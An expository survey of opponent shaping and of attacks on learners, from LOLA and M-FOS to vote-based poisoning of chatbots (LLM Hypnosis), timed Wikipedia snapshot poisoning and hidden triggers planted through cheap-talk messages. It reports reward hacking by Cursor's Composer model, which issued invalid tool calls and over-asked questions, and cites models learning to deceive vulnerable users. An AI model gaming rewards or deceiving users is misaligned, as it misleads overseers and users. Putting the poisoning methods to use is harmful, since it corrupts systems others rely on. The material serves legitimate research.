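SOS works less well when only one side adopts it. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) paired an SOS agent with a LOLA agent in the tandem game, and the LOLA agent exploited it. Two developers choosing between the methods therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both chose SOS, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses. Hutter expects competing developers to choose LOLA unless they can coordinate.

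### Agents that misjudge each other

Two LOLA agents also model each other incorrectly, because each assumes the other is a naive learner. Researchers suspected that this mistake caused the arrogant behavior. One possible correction is *second-order LOLA*, which assumes that the opponent uses ordinary LOLA. But if the opponent also uses second-order LOLA, that assumption is wrong too, and the same problem recurs at every higher order.

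Adding more levels of look-ahead doesn't always help. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) show that the predictions can grow without limit. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1 and both forces at zero, a naive update adds 2 to each force, LOLA adds 6, second-order LOLA adds 14, and third-order LOLA adds 30.

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, instead trains two neural networks to produce the two agents' updates. It adjusts the networks until each agent's update is the right gradient step given the update the other agent will actually make. COLA converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA. In matching pennies with a look-ahead rate of 10, COLA agents converged, while LOLA and SOS agents mostly did not.

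COLA also did well in an ultimatum game, in which one agent proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and both get nothing if the other refuses. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split, but at low rates every method reached the unfair one.

However, agents can still behave arrogantly when they predict each other's updates correctly. Willi and colleagues prove that such agents can move away from the fixed points of the tandem game, and their COLA agents did so in experiments. The researchers regard this as a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

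### The same behavior with different parameters

LOLA's update also depends on how the opponent's behavior is parameterized. Suppose agent 2 in the two-number game stores half of *y* instead of *y*. The possible plays and their payoffs stay the same, but a naive update with the same learning rate now moves *y* four times as far, so agent 1's steering term is four times as large. With a look-ahead rate of 1, both numbers end at 4 instead of 1, and agent 1's payoff is −4 instead of 0.5.

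*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA agents reliably learned tit-for-tat when they stored their five probabilities in the usual way, but never learned it when they stored the same range of policies using different combinations of numbers. LOLA also often failed when the policies were neural networks, especially when the reward for cooperating was low.

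POLA, an alternative to LOLA, limits how much an update changes the agent's action probabilities rather than its parameters, and assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. In its ideal form, agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it, if the calculation has a single best solution. An agent that can only observe its opponent's moves can therefore use any model of the opponent that fits them.

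The ideal update is usually too hard to compute, so Zhao and colleagues tested approximations. In the Coin Game, POLA agents cooperated more than LOLA agents. Having to model their opponents from observed moves made the POLA agents only slightly less cooperative. Zhao and colleagues' LOLA agents did much worse than those of Foerster and colleagues, but the setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

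POLA usually needs many simulated games for each update, and it has more settings to tune. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs less computation. It steers the opponent by changing the payoffs the opponent can expect from each action, without calculating the opponent's parameter updates. In the Coin Game, LOQA took 2 hours to train, compared with 8 for POLA, and an agent that takes every coin found it about as hard to exploit.

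LOLA's computational requirements are a bigger obstacle for language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) rules out LOLA because these requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters. The paper instead uses a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which makes an action more or less likely depending on whether it benefits the opponent and how well the agent has been doing. This method also preserves the game's Nash equilibria.

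### Exploiting a LOLA agent

An agent that steers others also learns, so another optimizer may be able to steer it in turn. Foerster and colleagues tested this by pairing a second-order LOLA agent with an ordinary LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma. The second-order agent scored −1.17, worse than the −1.04 it would have earned with ordinary LOLA. They concluded that neither agent had a reason to use higher-order LOLA, but warned that an adversary might be able to exploit LOLA by using a broader search instead of following gradients.

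In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced M-FOS, which learns by trial and error which policy to play next and needs no gradients of the opponent. They trained it both with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many candidates and keeps the best. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) describes MeVa, which follows gradients but considers the effect on many future updates.

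The table shows how each method did against LOLA, in average payoff per round.

| Optimizer's method | Prisoner's dilemma: optimizer | Prisoner's dilemma: LOLA | Matching pennies: optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 | not tested |
| M-FOS with PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 | 0.19 |
| M-FOS with a genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 | 0.10 |
| MeVa | −1.15 | −1.03 | 0.30 |

The genetic algorithm exploited LOLA so badly that the LOLA agent would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. But the result depended on the search method, since M-FOS trained with PPO only reached mutual cooperation. Cooijmans and colleagues also got −1.02 for both sides when they paired M-FOS with LOLA. LOLA is therefore exploitable in the prisoner's dilemma, but an optimizer may not find a strategy that exploits it.

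LOLA does worse in matching pennies, where three of the methods won consistently. A no-regret learner's average loss in this game would shrink toward zero as play continued, but LOLA has no such guarantee. Cooijmans and colleagues note that there is no limit on how abruptly M-FOS can change its policy. LOLA assumes that its opponent takes small steps along a gradient, so abrupt changes can make its predictions wrong.

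Vulnerability to exploitation can also lead to cooperation if both sides try to steer each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) found that adapting to opponents during a single episode made agents vulnerable to extortion, and that the resulting pressure to shape each other led them to cooperate.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each would prefer that the other swerve. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins 1 point from the other, and they each lose 100 if neither swerves. A LOLA agent usually commits to going straight after a single update. This works well against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 points each.

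The agent that commits first has the advantage. M-FOS averaged −0.94 against LOLA when it started from a random policy, but 0.5 when it could choose its first policy and commit before LOLA did.

Hutter used a milder version of chicken, with payoffs from −30 to 40, to test whether developers would gain by raising the look-ahead rate. The agents could also predict each other's choices, and all had an actual learning rate of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 earned no more than an opponent with a rate of 1. In chicken, it averaged 33 to its opponent's 10. Against an opponent with a look-ahead rate of 10, it averaged 39 to its opponent's 1, so a developer could lose by setting the rate either too low or too high.

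## Steering a learner through behavior alone

LOLA needs its opponent's payoffs and parameters, or good estimates of them. An optimizer can also steer a learner without calculating the learner's updates, by behaving so that some responses yield higher payoffs than others and letting the learner find the higher-payoff ones on its own.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that either player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, using a strategy that depends only on the previous round. An *extortion strategy* sets this relationship so that the player using it gets the larger share of any gain from cooperating.

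The payoffs from the previous section give a simple example. Each player gets −2 when both defect. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the optimizer always defects after the learner defects, and cooperates with probability *q* after the learner cooperates. If the learner cooperates in a fraction *c* of the rounds, the optimizer cooperates in a fraction *qc*. Over a long game without discounting, their average payoffs are

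learner: −2 + (2*q* − 1)*c*

optimizer: −2 + (2 − *q*)*c*.

If *q* is above one half, the learner earns more the more it cooperates, so a learner that adjusts toward higher payoffs will drift toward full cooperation. But for every point the learner gains over mutual defection, the optimizer gains (2 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1) points, a ratio called the *extortion factor*. The table shows what each side earns once the learner always cooperates.

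| Chance that the optimizer repays cooperation | Extortion factor | Optimizer's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 80% | 2 | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| 71% | 3 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| 60% | 7 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

The strategy is tit-for-tat when the factor is 1, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out. As *q* falls toward one half, the optimizer's payoff approaches −0.5, its Stackelberg value in the repeated game. The optimizer can't get more than this from a learner that best-responds, because the learner can always get at least −2 by defecting.

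Extortion works best when only one side adapts. If two extortioners play each other, each cooperates less often than the other just did, and both end up defecting. Lu and colleagues note that a learner could also resist if it knew the extortioner might change its policy. It could refuse to cooperate, accepting a payoff of −2 until the extortioner offered better terms.

People often give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated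 about as often with both kinds of program.

### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

An extortion strategy stays the same throughout. An optimizer may do better by changing its policy as the learner changes, and M-FOS, the method that beat LOLA in the previous section, learns how to do this by trial and error. It treats a whole episode of the original game as a single move in a larger game:

1. The optimizer chooses a policy and plays one episode against the learner.
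2. The learner updates its own policy in its usual way.
3. The optimizer chooses its policy for the next episode, taking into account what it has observed.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, the optimizer updates its method of choosing policies to increase its total payoff across all of them. The learner then starts again from a new initial policy.

*Leading the Pack* (2023) calls each full sequence of episodes a *trial*. The learner updates after every episode, but the optimizer updates its parameters only after the trial. The optimizer's reward covers the whole trial, so the optimizer can learn to accept a loss in early episodes for a larger gain later, without modeling how the learner updates.

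In the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, M-FOS had direct access to the learner's latest policy, so it didn't rely on behavior alone. Each trial lasted 100 episodes. The table shows the average payoff per round for M-FOS and LOLA, each playing against a naive learner.

| Game | M-FOS | Naive learner | LOLA | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.30 | −1.52 |
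| Matching pennies | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Chicken | 0.97 | −1.03 | 0.94 | −0.97 |

Against M-FOS trained with PPO, the naive learner scored worse in the prisoner's dilemma than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. No fixed extortion strategy can push a learner that best-responds below −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and something like extortion. A naive learner takes only a small step at each update, so it kept cooperating for a while after M-FOS started to defect. When M-FOS was trained with a genetic algorithm instead, it averaged −0.75 and the learner averaged −1.69.

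In matching pennies, M-FOS steered the learner's policy in a cycle and adjusted its own play ahead of each change. Despite updating, the learner lost 0.2 points per round, as much as the player in the second section who shows heads 60% of the time and never changes.

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a learner that is given M-FOS's next policy and calculates a near-best response before playing. M-FOS averaged −0.71, less than it had earned against the naive learner, because this opponent had no delay to exploit. Its policy closely resembled extortion, although nobody had programmed it to extort.

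The Coin Game is a better test of steering by behavior alone because in that game M-FOS saw only the learner's past moves. Against a learner trained with PPO, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62, while two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. When the learner played M-FOS, it picked up a larger share of its own color of coin, which left more of the other coins for M-FOS.

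The same method can produce cooperation. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. Training them together from the start would have been unstable, so Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners and gradually replaced those with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits opponents when it trains against naive learners and reciprocates when it trains against itself.

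The main difficulty is the number of times the learner has to update. With PPO, Lu and colleagues used batches of 4,096 trials, or 409,600 learner updates, in the three simpler games. That is feasible when the learner's whole policy is five probabilities, but it would be extremely expensive if every update meant retraining a large model. The optimizer also has to restart the learner for each trial, which an outsider can't do with a deployed product. The outsider would have to train the optimizer on a copy or a simulation and hope that the real learner reacted similarly.

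### Messages that change what a learner learns

M-FOS affects the learner's payoffs directly because the two play a game together. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues asked how much an optimizer could achieve without this direct influence. The learner performs a task alone, and the optimizer can only add a message to what the learner sees. The message has no effect on the task or the rewards. They compare the message to a tag that someone attaches to content in a recommender system, or to an interactive billboard in the background of a self-driving car's training data.

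The optimizer can't see the learner's actions or parameters. It has to send the same message whenever the same situation arises, and it can change which message it sends only after the learner finishes a full training run.

An adversary cannot use messages to manipulate a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every combination of situation and message, provided that the entries start out the same for every message. Each situation always comes with the same message, so the messages only relabel the entries. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so what it learns in one situation can change its behavior in another. An adversary can choose messages that make this interference much worse.

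Lu and colleagues trained the optimizer with *evolution strategies*, which try many random changes and move in the direction of those that work best. They tested it on four simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart and steering a robot arm to a target. When the optimizer was trained to make the learner fail, the learner received far less reward during training than it did with random or blank messages. In the pole-balancing task, the learner's updates from early in an episode conflicted with those from later in the episode. When the optimizer was trained to help, the updates reinforced each other and the learner improved faster than usual.

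Another experiment used an adversary that updated alongside the learner. It had more freedom, since it could randomize its messages and change them during training, but it didn't plan for how the learner would develop. The learner eventually learned to ignore it.

In another version, the optimizer used messages during training to plant a hidden association in the learner, then used different messages to control it after training. The robot arm had learned to reach for a blue circle, but the optimizer could steer it to any chosen point almost as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly.

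The optimizer had never practiced on the learner it controlled. Its training messages made separately trained learners respond similarly to later messages, so a method that worked on one worked on the others. An optimizer that can reproduce the learner's training procedure may therefore not need the learner's actual parameters.

The method needs many practice learners. For the pole-balancing task, Lu and colleagues trained 8,388,608 of them from scratch, which took only two hours on four graphics processors because the learners were tiny. The robot arm task took 20 hours.

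### Poisoning a learner through a peer

*Poisoning* means supplying data or feedback chosen to change what a model learns. Many studies of poisoning assume that the attacker can alter the learner's rewards or the rules of its environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) instead considers an attacker that controls another agent in the same environment, called the learner's *peer*. The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a target policy while changing the peer's usual behavior as little as possible, to avoid attracting attention.

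This kind of attack isn't always possible. Suppose the peer chooses *a* or *b*, and the learner earns 1 if it makes the same choice. The learner can also do nothing and earn a fixed reward *r* less than 1. The peer normally plays *a*, so the learner does too. The optimizer wants the learner to do nothing.

The optimizer's best strategy is to make the peer unpredictable. If the peer plays *a* and *b* equally often, the learner earns 0.5 on average from either choice, so doing nothing, which earns *r*, is better only if *r* is above 0.5. Any other mix gives the learner a choice that succeeds more than half of the time. If *r* is 0.4, no behavior by the peer can make doing nothing the better choice. An attacker who could change the rewards would raise *r* above 1.

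Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works in every case. An optimizer may still find an attack in a particular environment.

One experiment involves a warehouse. The learner decides how much stock to buy, and the peer determines demand, which normally varies at random between 0 and 9 items. The optimizer's goal is for the learner to restock to exactly 7 items every time. The search method found patterns of demand that taught the learner this policy while departing less from normal demand than simpler attacks did.

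The attack became harder, and sometimes impossible, when the optimizer controlled only part of the peer's behavior. It also became harder when the learner optimized less precisely, because a learner that accepts nearly optimal policies may choose one of several. The optimizer then has to make the target policy better than the alternatives by a wider margin.

### Shaping language model agents

M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to choose how the first should play, which scales poorly to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduces ShapeLLM, which needs only one model and puts the information for steering into its prompt. The researchers tested it with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Both players were copies of this model, and each moved by producing a single letter.

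The learner's prompt described the game and what both players had done in the previous round (the *history*). The optimizer's prompt also contained a running count of every outcome so far in the trial (the *context*), such as how many times both players had cooperated. The history lets a player respond to its opponent's latest move, while the context shows how the opponent's behavior has changed across its updates. The context used counts instead of a full record so that the prompt wouldn't keep getting longer.

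A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. Both agents used PPO, but the learner updated after every episode and the optimizer only at the end of the trial. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table shows their average payoffs per round, with results from two ordinary learners for comparison.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Optimizer | Learner facing the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
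| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the optimizer | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

This version of the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. The optimizer's payoff of 3.96 means it defected almost every time while the learner kept cooperating. The optimizer had cooperated often at first, then at a moderate level for a while, and then less and less.

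The learner could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting, as it learned to do against another ordinary learner. It may have failed to do so because a model that almost always cooperates collects little evidence that defecting would raise its payoff. A similar problem arose when the actions were listed in reverse order. Both models then began with nearly fixed choices, and in some runs they never changed them until they were given a reward for trying both actions.

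In matching pennies, the optimizer won more than 99% of the rounds. Unlike a no-regret algorithm, PPO doesn't protect a learner from such losses.

Steering helped both players in the *stag hunt*, in which each can hunt a stag or a hare. They earn 4 each if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the hare is safer and earns 1 or 3. Both players ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs without an optimizer, but both ended up hunting the stag in every run that had one.

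In the last game in the table, the researchers raised the optimizer's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The learner's payoffs stayed the same, so it would still have earned more by defecting alone than by cooperating. But the optimizer taught it to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86 instead of 1. Whether ShapeLLM exploited or helped the learner therefore depended on the optimizer's payoffs.

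The optimizer's extra information doesn't explain its advantage. An ordinary learner given a count of the outcomes within each episode still got 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and about zero in matching pennies. In chicken, its average rose to 2.60, but that depended on which letters stood for the actions. When its opponent's actions had different letters, the better-informed learner got 1.00 and the opponent got 3.00.

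ShapeLLM also worked against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. It was less effective when the prompt showed the payoffs in a table, but the optimizer still averaged 3.50 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 0.53 for the learner. The researchers tuned the optimizer's training settings separately for different games and opponents, which a real adversary might not be able to do.

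These experiments used one very small model in games with two actions, and the players couldn't talk to each other. Larger models might notice that an opponent had stopped cooperating, or they might be better at steering others.

### Methods that aim for mutual cooperation

LOQA and Advantage Alignment, the alternatives to LOLA from the previous section that need less computation, aim to produce agents that cooperate without letting others take advantage of them. LOQA assumes that the opponent favors actions with higher expected payoffs, choosing each action with probability proportional to *e*^*Q*, where *Q* is the total payoff the opponent can expect after taking it.

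In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, the opponent gains 1 immediately by defecting, and the agent's cooperation in the next round is worth 1.92 to the opponent after discounting. If the agent responds the same way whatever the opponent does, cooperating is worse for the opponent by 1, and LOQA predicts that the opponent will cooperate 27% of the time. If the agent copies the opponent's last move, cooperating is better for the opponent by 0.92 over these two rounds, and the prediction rises to 72%. The agent can therefore predict that reciprocating will bring it more cooperation.

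Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA agents that averaged a reward of 0.3 per round with each other in the Coin Game, close to the 0.35 that two unconditional cooperators would get. LOQA met the researchers' strictest standard for cooperating and resisting defectors in every run on grids up to six squares wide, whereas POLA and M-FOS failed to meet it on every grid wider than three. LOQA's main weakness is its assumption that the opponent's choices follow expected payoffs, so it may not be able to steer an opponent whose choices don't.

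Advantage Alignment simplifies the calculation further. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* replaces the agent's own advantage, *A*₁, with

*A*₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × *A*₂,

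where *A*₂ is the opponent's advantage and β is how strongly the opponent responds to expected payoffs.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.3 for the agent and 0.5 for the opponent, and βγ is 0.9. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the formula gives −0.3 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate even though its own advantage from cooperating is negative. If they add up to −2, the result is −1.2, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. The agent thus rewards the opponent after things have gone well for the agent and punishes it after they have gone badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produced something close to tit-for-tat.

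*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more than two agents by adding up the advantages of all the other agents. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for influencing what opponents believe. It improved behavior in some controlled games, but in more complex games with hidden roles the results depended heavily on how accurately the agent estimated payoffs and on the size of its gradients.

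*Learning-aware policy gradients* are closer to M-FOS. They credit an action with both its immediate payoff and its effect on the other agent's later updates. Weis and colleagues, who found that mutual pressure to extort can lead to cooperation, cite this method as work they build on.

### Can cooperative agents resist exploitation?

The available tests are encouraging but limited. Against an opponent that always defects in the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged −0.05, about the same as POLA's −0.03. Advantage Alignment agents also withstood constant defectors in both the Coin Game and a negotiation game. Agents trained to maximize the two sides' combined payoff cooperated well with each other in the negotiation game, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them.

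Advantage Alignment also did well in a larger game in which seven agents harvest apples from shared bushes. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so overharvesting can destroy the supply permanently. Five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two agents that overharvested. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores zero. The highest score from any other method was 0.94.

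All of these tests matched agents that had finished training against opponents that hadn't trained specifically to beat them. Even KataGo would have passed such a test.

In the prisoner's dilemma, there is a stronger reason to expect an agent that has finished training to resist exploitation. An agent that plays exact tit-for-tat cooperates as often as its opponent does, apart from the first round, so over a long game the opponent can't average more than −1. But this protection lasts only while the agent keeps retaliating, and further training can make it stop.

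In experiments by Aghajohari and colleagues, LOQA agents that trained together for long enough in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated all the time. Their training data then no longer showed what happens after a defection, and the agents became less likely to retaliate. A patient optimizer might be able to cause the same change deliberately by cooperating through several rounds of retraining, then exploit it by defecting.

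In the Coin Game, LOQA agents trained against a store of up to 10,000 of their own earlier versions. Agents trained without this store cooperated less with each other and lost more to opponents that always defected. Keeping old opponents in the training data probably helped KataGo in a similar way.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, one learner started out well protected and lost that protection by updating. They trained it to choose a good initial policy, which turned out to be close to tit-for-tat, and then let it update naively. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did well against every method they tried except M-FOS. Against M-FOS it averaged −1.86, while M-FOS averaged −0.67. It could have held M-FOS to about −1 by never changing its tit-for-tat policy.

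## Manipulating models that are retrained on user feedback

The optimizers in the last two sections mostly influenced a learner by playing games with it. Many AI products learn from their users' reactions, such as votes on an answer or a programmer's decision to keep a suggested edit. Someone who wants to change how such a product behaves can supply misleading reactions and wait for the developer to train on them.

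### A coding model with a five-hour loop

Cursor is a code editor built around language models. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it is now called Grok Build. Before the acquisition, its engineers published accounts of two fast retraining loops.

The first loop trained Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns an average of

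0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each version before it could compute the next update. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

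To see how false reactions could affect this kind of training, suppose honest users accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time, so the model should learn not to show it. If a share *a* of the people who see it are hostile and always accept, the overall acceptance rate is 0.2(1 − *a*) + *a*, which passes 25% once *a* is above 6.25%. If honest users accept it only 5% of the time, *a* has to be above 21%. For a suggestion that comes up 100 times in a round, that means 7 or 22 false acceptances. For one that comes up a million times, it means about 62,500 or 210,500.

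The second loop trained Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe its steps:

1. Cursor records how users respond to the current version and converts their responses into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.
2. The training program works out how to adjust the model's parameters and updates them.
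3. Cursor runs the updated version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting data from it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

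### When the model games its reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two problems with Composer's rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

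The second problem was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward.

Neither problem involved hostile users. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with gaming its reward when it trains on real users than in a simulated test, because people who need working code will notice and object. But this argument assumes that users want the model to work well and can tell when it doesn't.

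Even honest users can reward bad behavior. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User\* Feedback* found that optimizing for user feedback reliably produced models that manipulated and deceived people, and that the models targeted the users most vulnerable to this. A hostile user can approve of bad behavior deliberately.

### Earlier attacks on systems that learn from the public

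Spammers have manipulated feedback for years. Email services let users mark messages as spam or not spam and train their filters on the reports. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, said that spammers had tried at least four times within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter on a large scale, by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter, failed more publicly in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay is a less clear example of poisoning than the Gmail case because it would repeat messages on request, so some of its worst posts required no learning.

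An attacker can also exploit the timing of data collection. Many language models train on copies of Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a regular schedule. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but any vandalism present when Wikipedia copies an article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy a given article and make a malicious edit just beforehand. They did not carry out the attack, but they estimated that it could alter about 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot.

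Predicting when a snapshot will be taken greatly improves an attacker's chances. Suppose Wikipedia takes a snapshot every two weeks and editors remove a false statement after ten minutes. An edit made at a random time has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting into the snapshot, but an attacker who knows the snapshot time to within a few minutes is almost certain to succeed. Timing matters less in a loop like Composer's, which collects data continuously, because reactions from any time of day can affect some version of the model.

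### Changing a model for everyone with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can teach a chatbot new false claims by voting on its answers, and that the chatbot then repeats those claims to other people. This works even though the user can only approve or disapprove of what the model has written, and many other people also vote.

The attacker phrases a request so that the model sometimes gives the true answer and sometimes the false one, then votes for the false one. The attack depends on this uncertainty. Hilel and colleagues trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a standard method for learning from votes, which is based on the quantity

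*r* = ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer).

KTO adjusts the model to raise *r* for answers that users liked and lower it for answers they disliked. If the model already gives an answer 99% of the time, *r* can rise only to about 0.01, so an upvote barely changes the model. If it gives the answer 50% of the time, *r* can rise to 0.69. If it never gives the answer, the attacker can't upvote it.

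The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. They mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary votes from a public dataset, trained the model on the mixture, and asked it questions with one true and one false answer. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer the higher probability.

| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's votes | Ordinary votes | Before the attack | After the attack |
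|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| The same, using the question others would ask | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure program code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

In the last experiment, the attacker promoted code that skips a security check when it connects to a financial service, which could let someone intercept the data. The attacks barely changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

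These percentages make the attack look stronger than it would be in an ordinary conversation. A model with no preference between the two answers would score 50%, so a score of 51% means that the attack made the model unsure, although it had rejected the false answer almost every time before. A later poster, *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues, reports that when the model wrote its own answers, it repeated the claim about the fictional animal 11% of the time, compared with 65% on the two-choice test. For the false financial news, the figures were 8% and 86.7%. These lower rates are still a serious problem if millions of people use the model, but a user who asked once would usually not see the false claim.

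According to the poster, the effect depends on the number of malicious votes, regardless of the number of ordinary votes. The 2025 results only partly support this. A thousand malicious votes raised the rate of false answers by 58 percentage points when there were 2,000 ordinary votes, but by 41 points when there were 10,000.

The ordinary votes were also unlikely to correct the false claims, because they came from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on and concerned unrelated subjects. This is realistic for an invented animal that nobody else asks about. But if an attacker promoted false news about Apple, many other users would probably ask about Apple and might vote against the false answers.

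The 2025 experiments used one training method. The conference version, *LLM Hypnosis* (2026), reports that the effect also appears with a second standard method, direct preference optimization. The poster adds a test of the attack's first step on larger models. GPT-5 gave the planted answer to the attacker's request 43% of the time, so an attacker would have had planted answers to vote for. The test doesn't show whether such votes would change GPT-5.

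### A competitor that distorts a rival's feedback

A company might want to make a competitor's product worse without promoting any particular claim. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies this for image generators that show users several pictures, let them choose one, and train the next version on the chosen pictures. The attacking company recruits people to choose pictures that most users would not want.

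Suppose a share φ of the choices come from these recruits. When users choose among many pictures at once, the share of pictures of type *x* changes with each retraining as follows:

new share = old share × [(1 − φ) × *w*(*x*)/*W* + φ × *v*(*x*)/*V*].

Here *w*(*x*) is how strongly honest users favor type *x*, *W* is the average of *w* over the pictures the model currently makes, and *v* and *V* are the same quantities for the recruits. If φ is zero, types with above-average *w* become more common with each retraining, and the model ends up making only what users like best.

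For example, suppose a generator initially produces half cats and half dogs. Honest users favor cats three to one, while the recruits favor dogs three to one. The last column shows the result if half of the training data is real photos, split evenly between cats and dogs.

| Recruits' share of choices | Cats after one retraining | Cats in the long run | Cats in the long run with half real photos |
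|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 100% | 68% |
| 20% | 65% | 100% | 62% |
| 30% | 60% | 90% | 58% |
| 40% | 55% | 70% | 54% |
| 60% | 45% | 30% | 46% |

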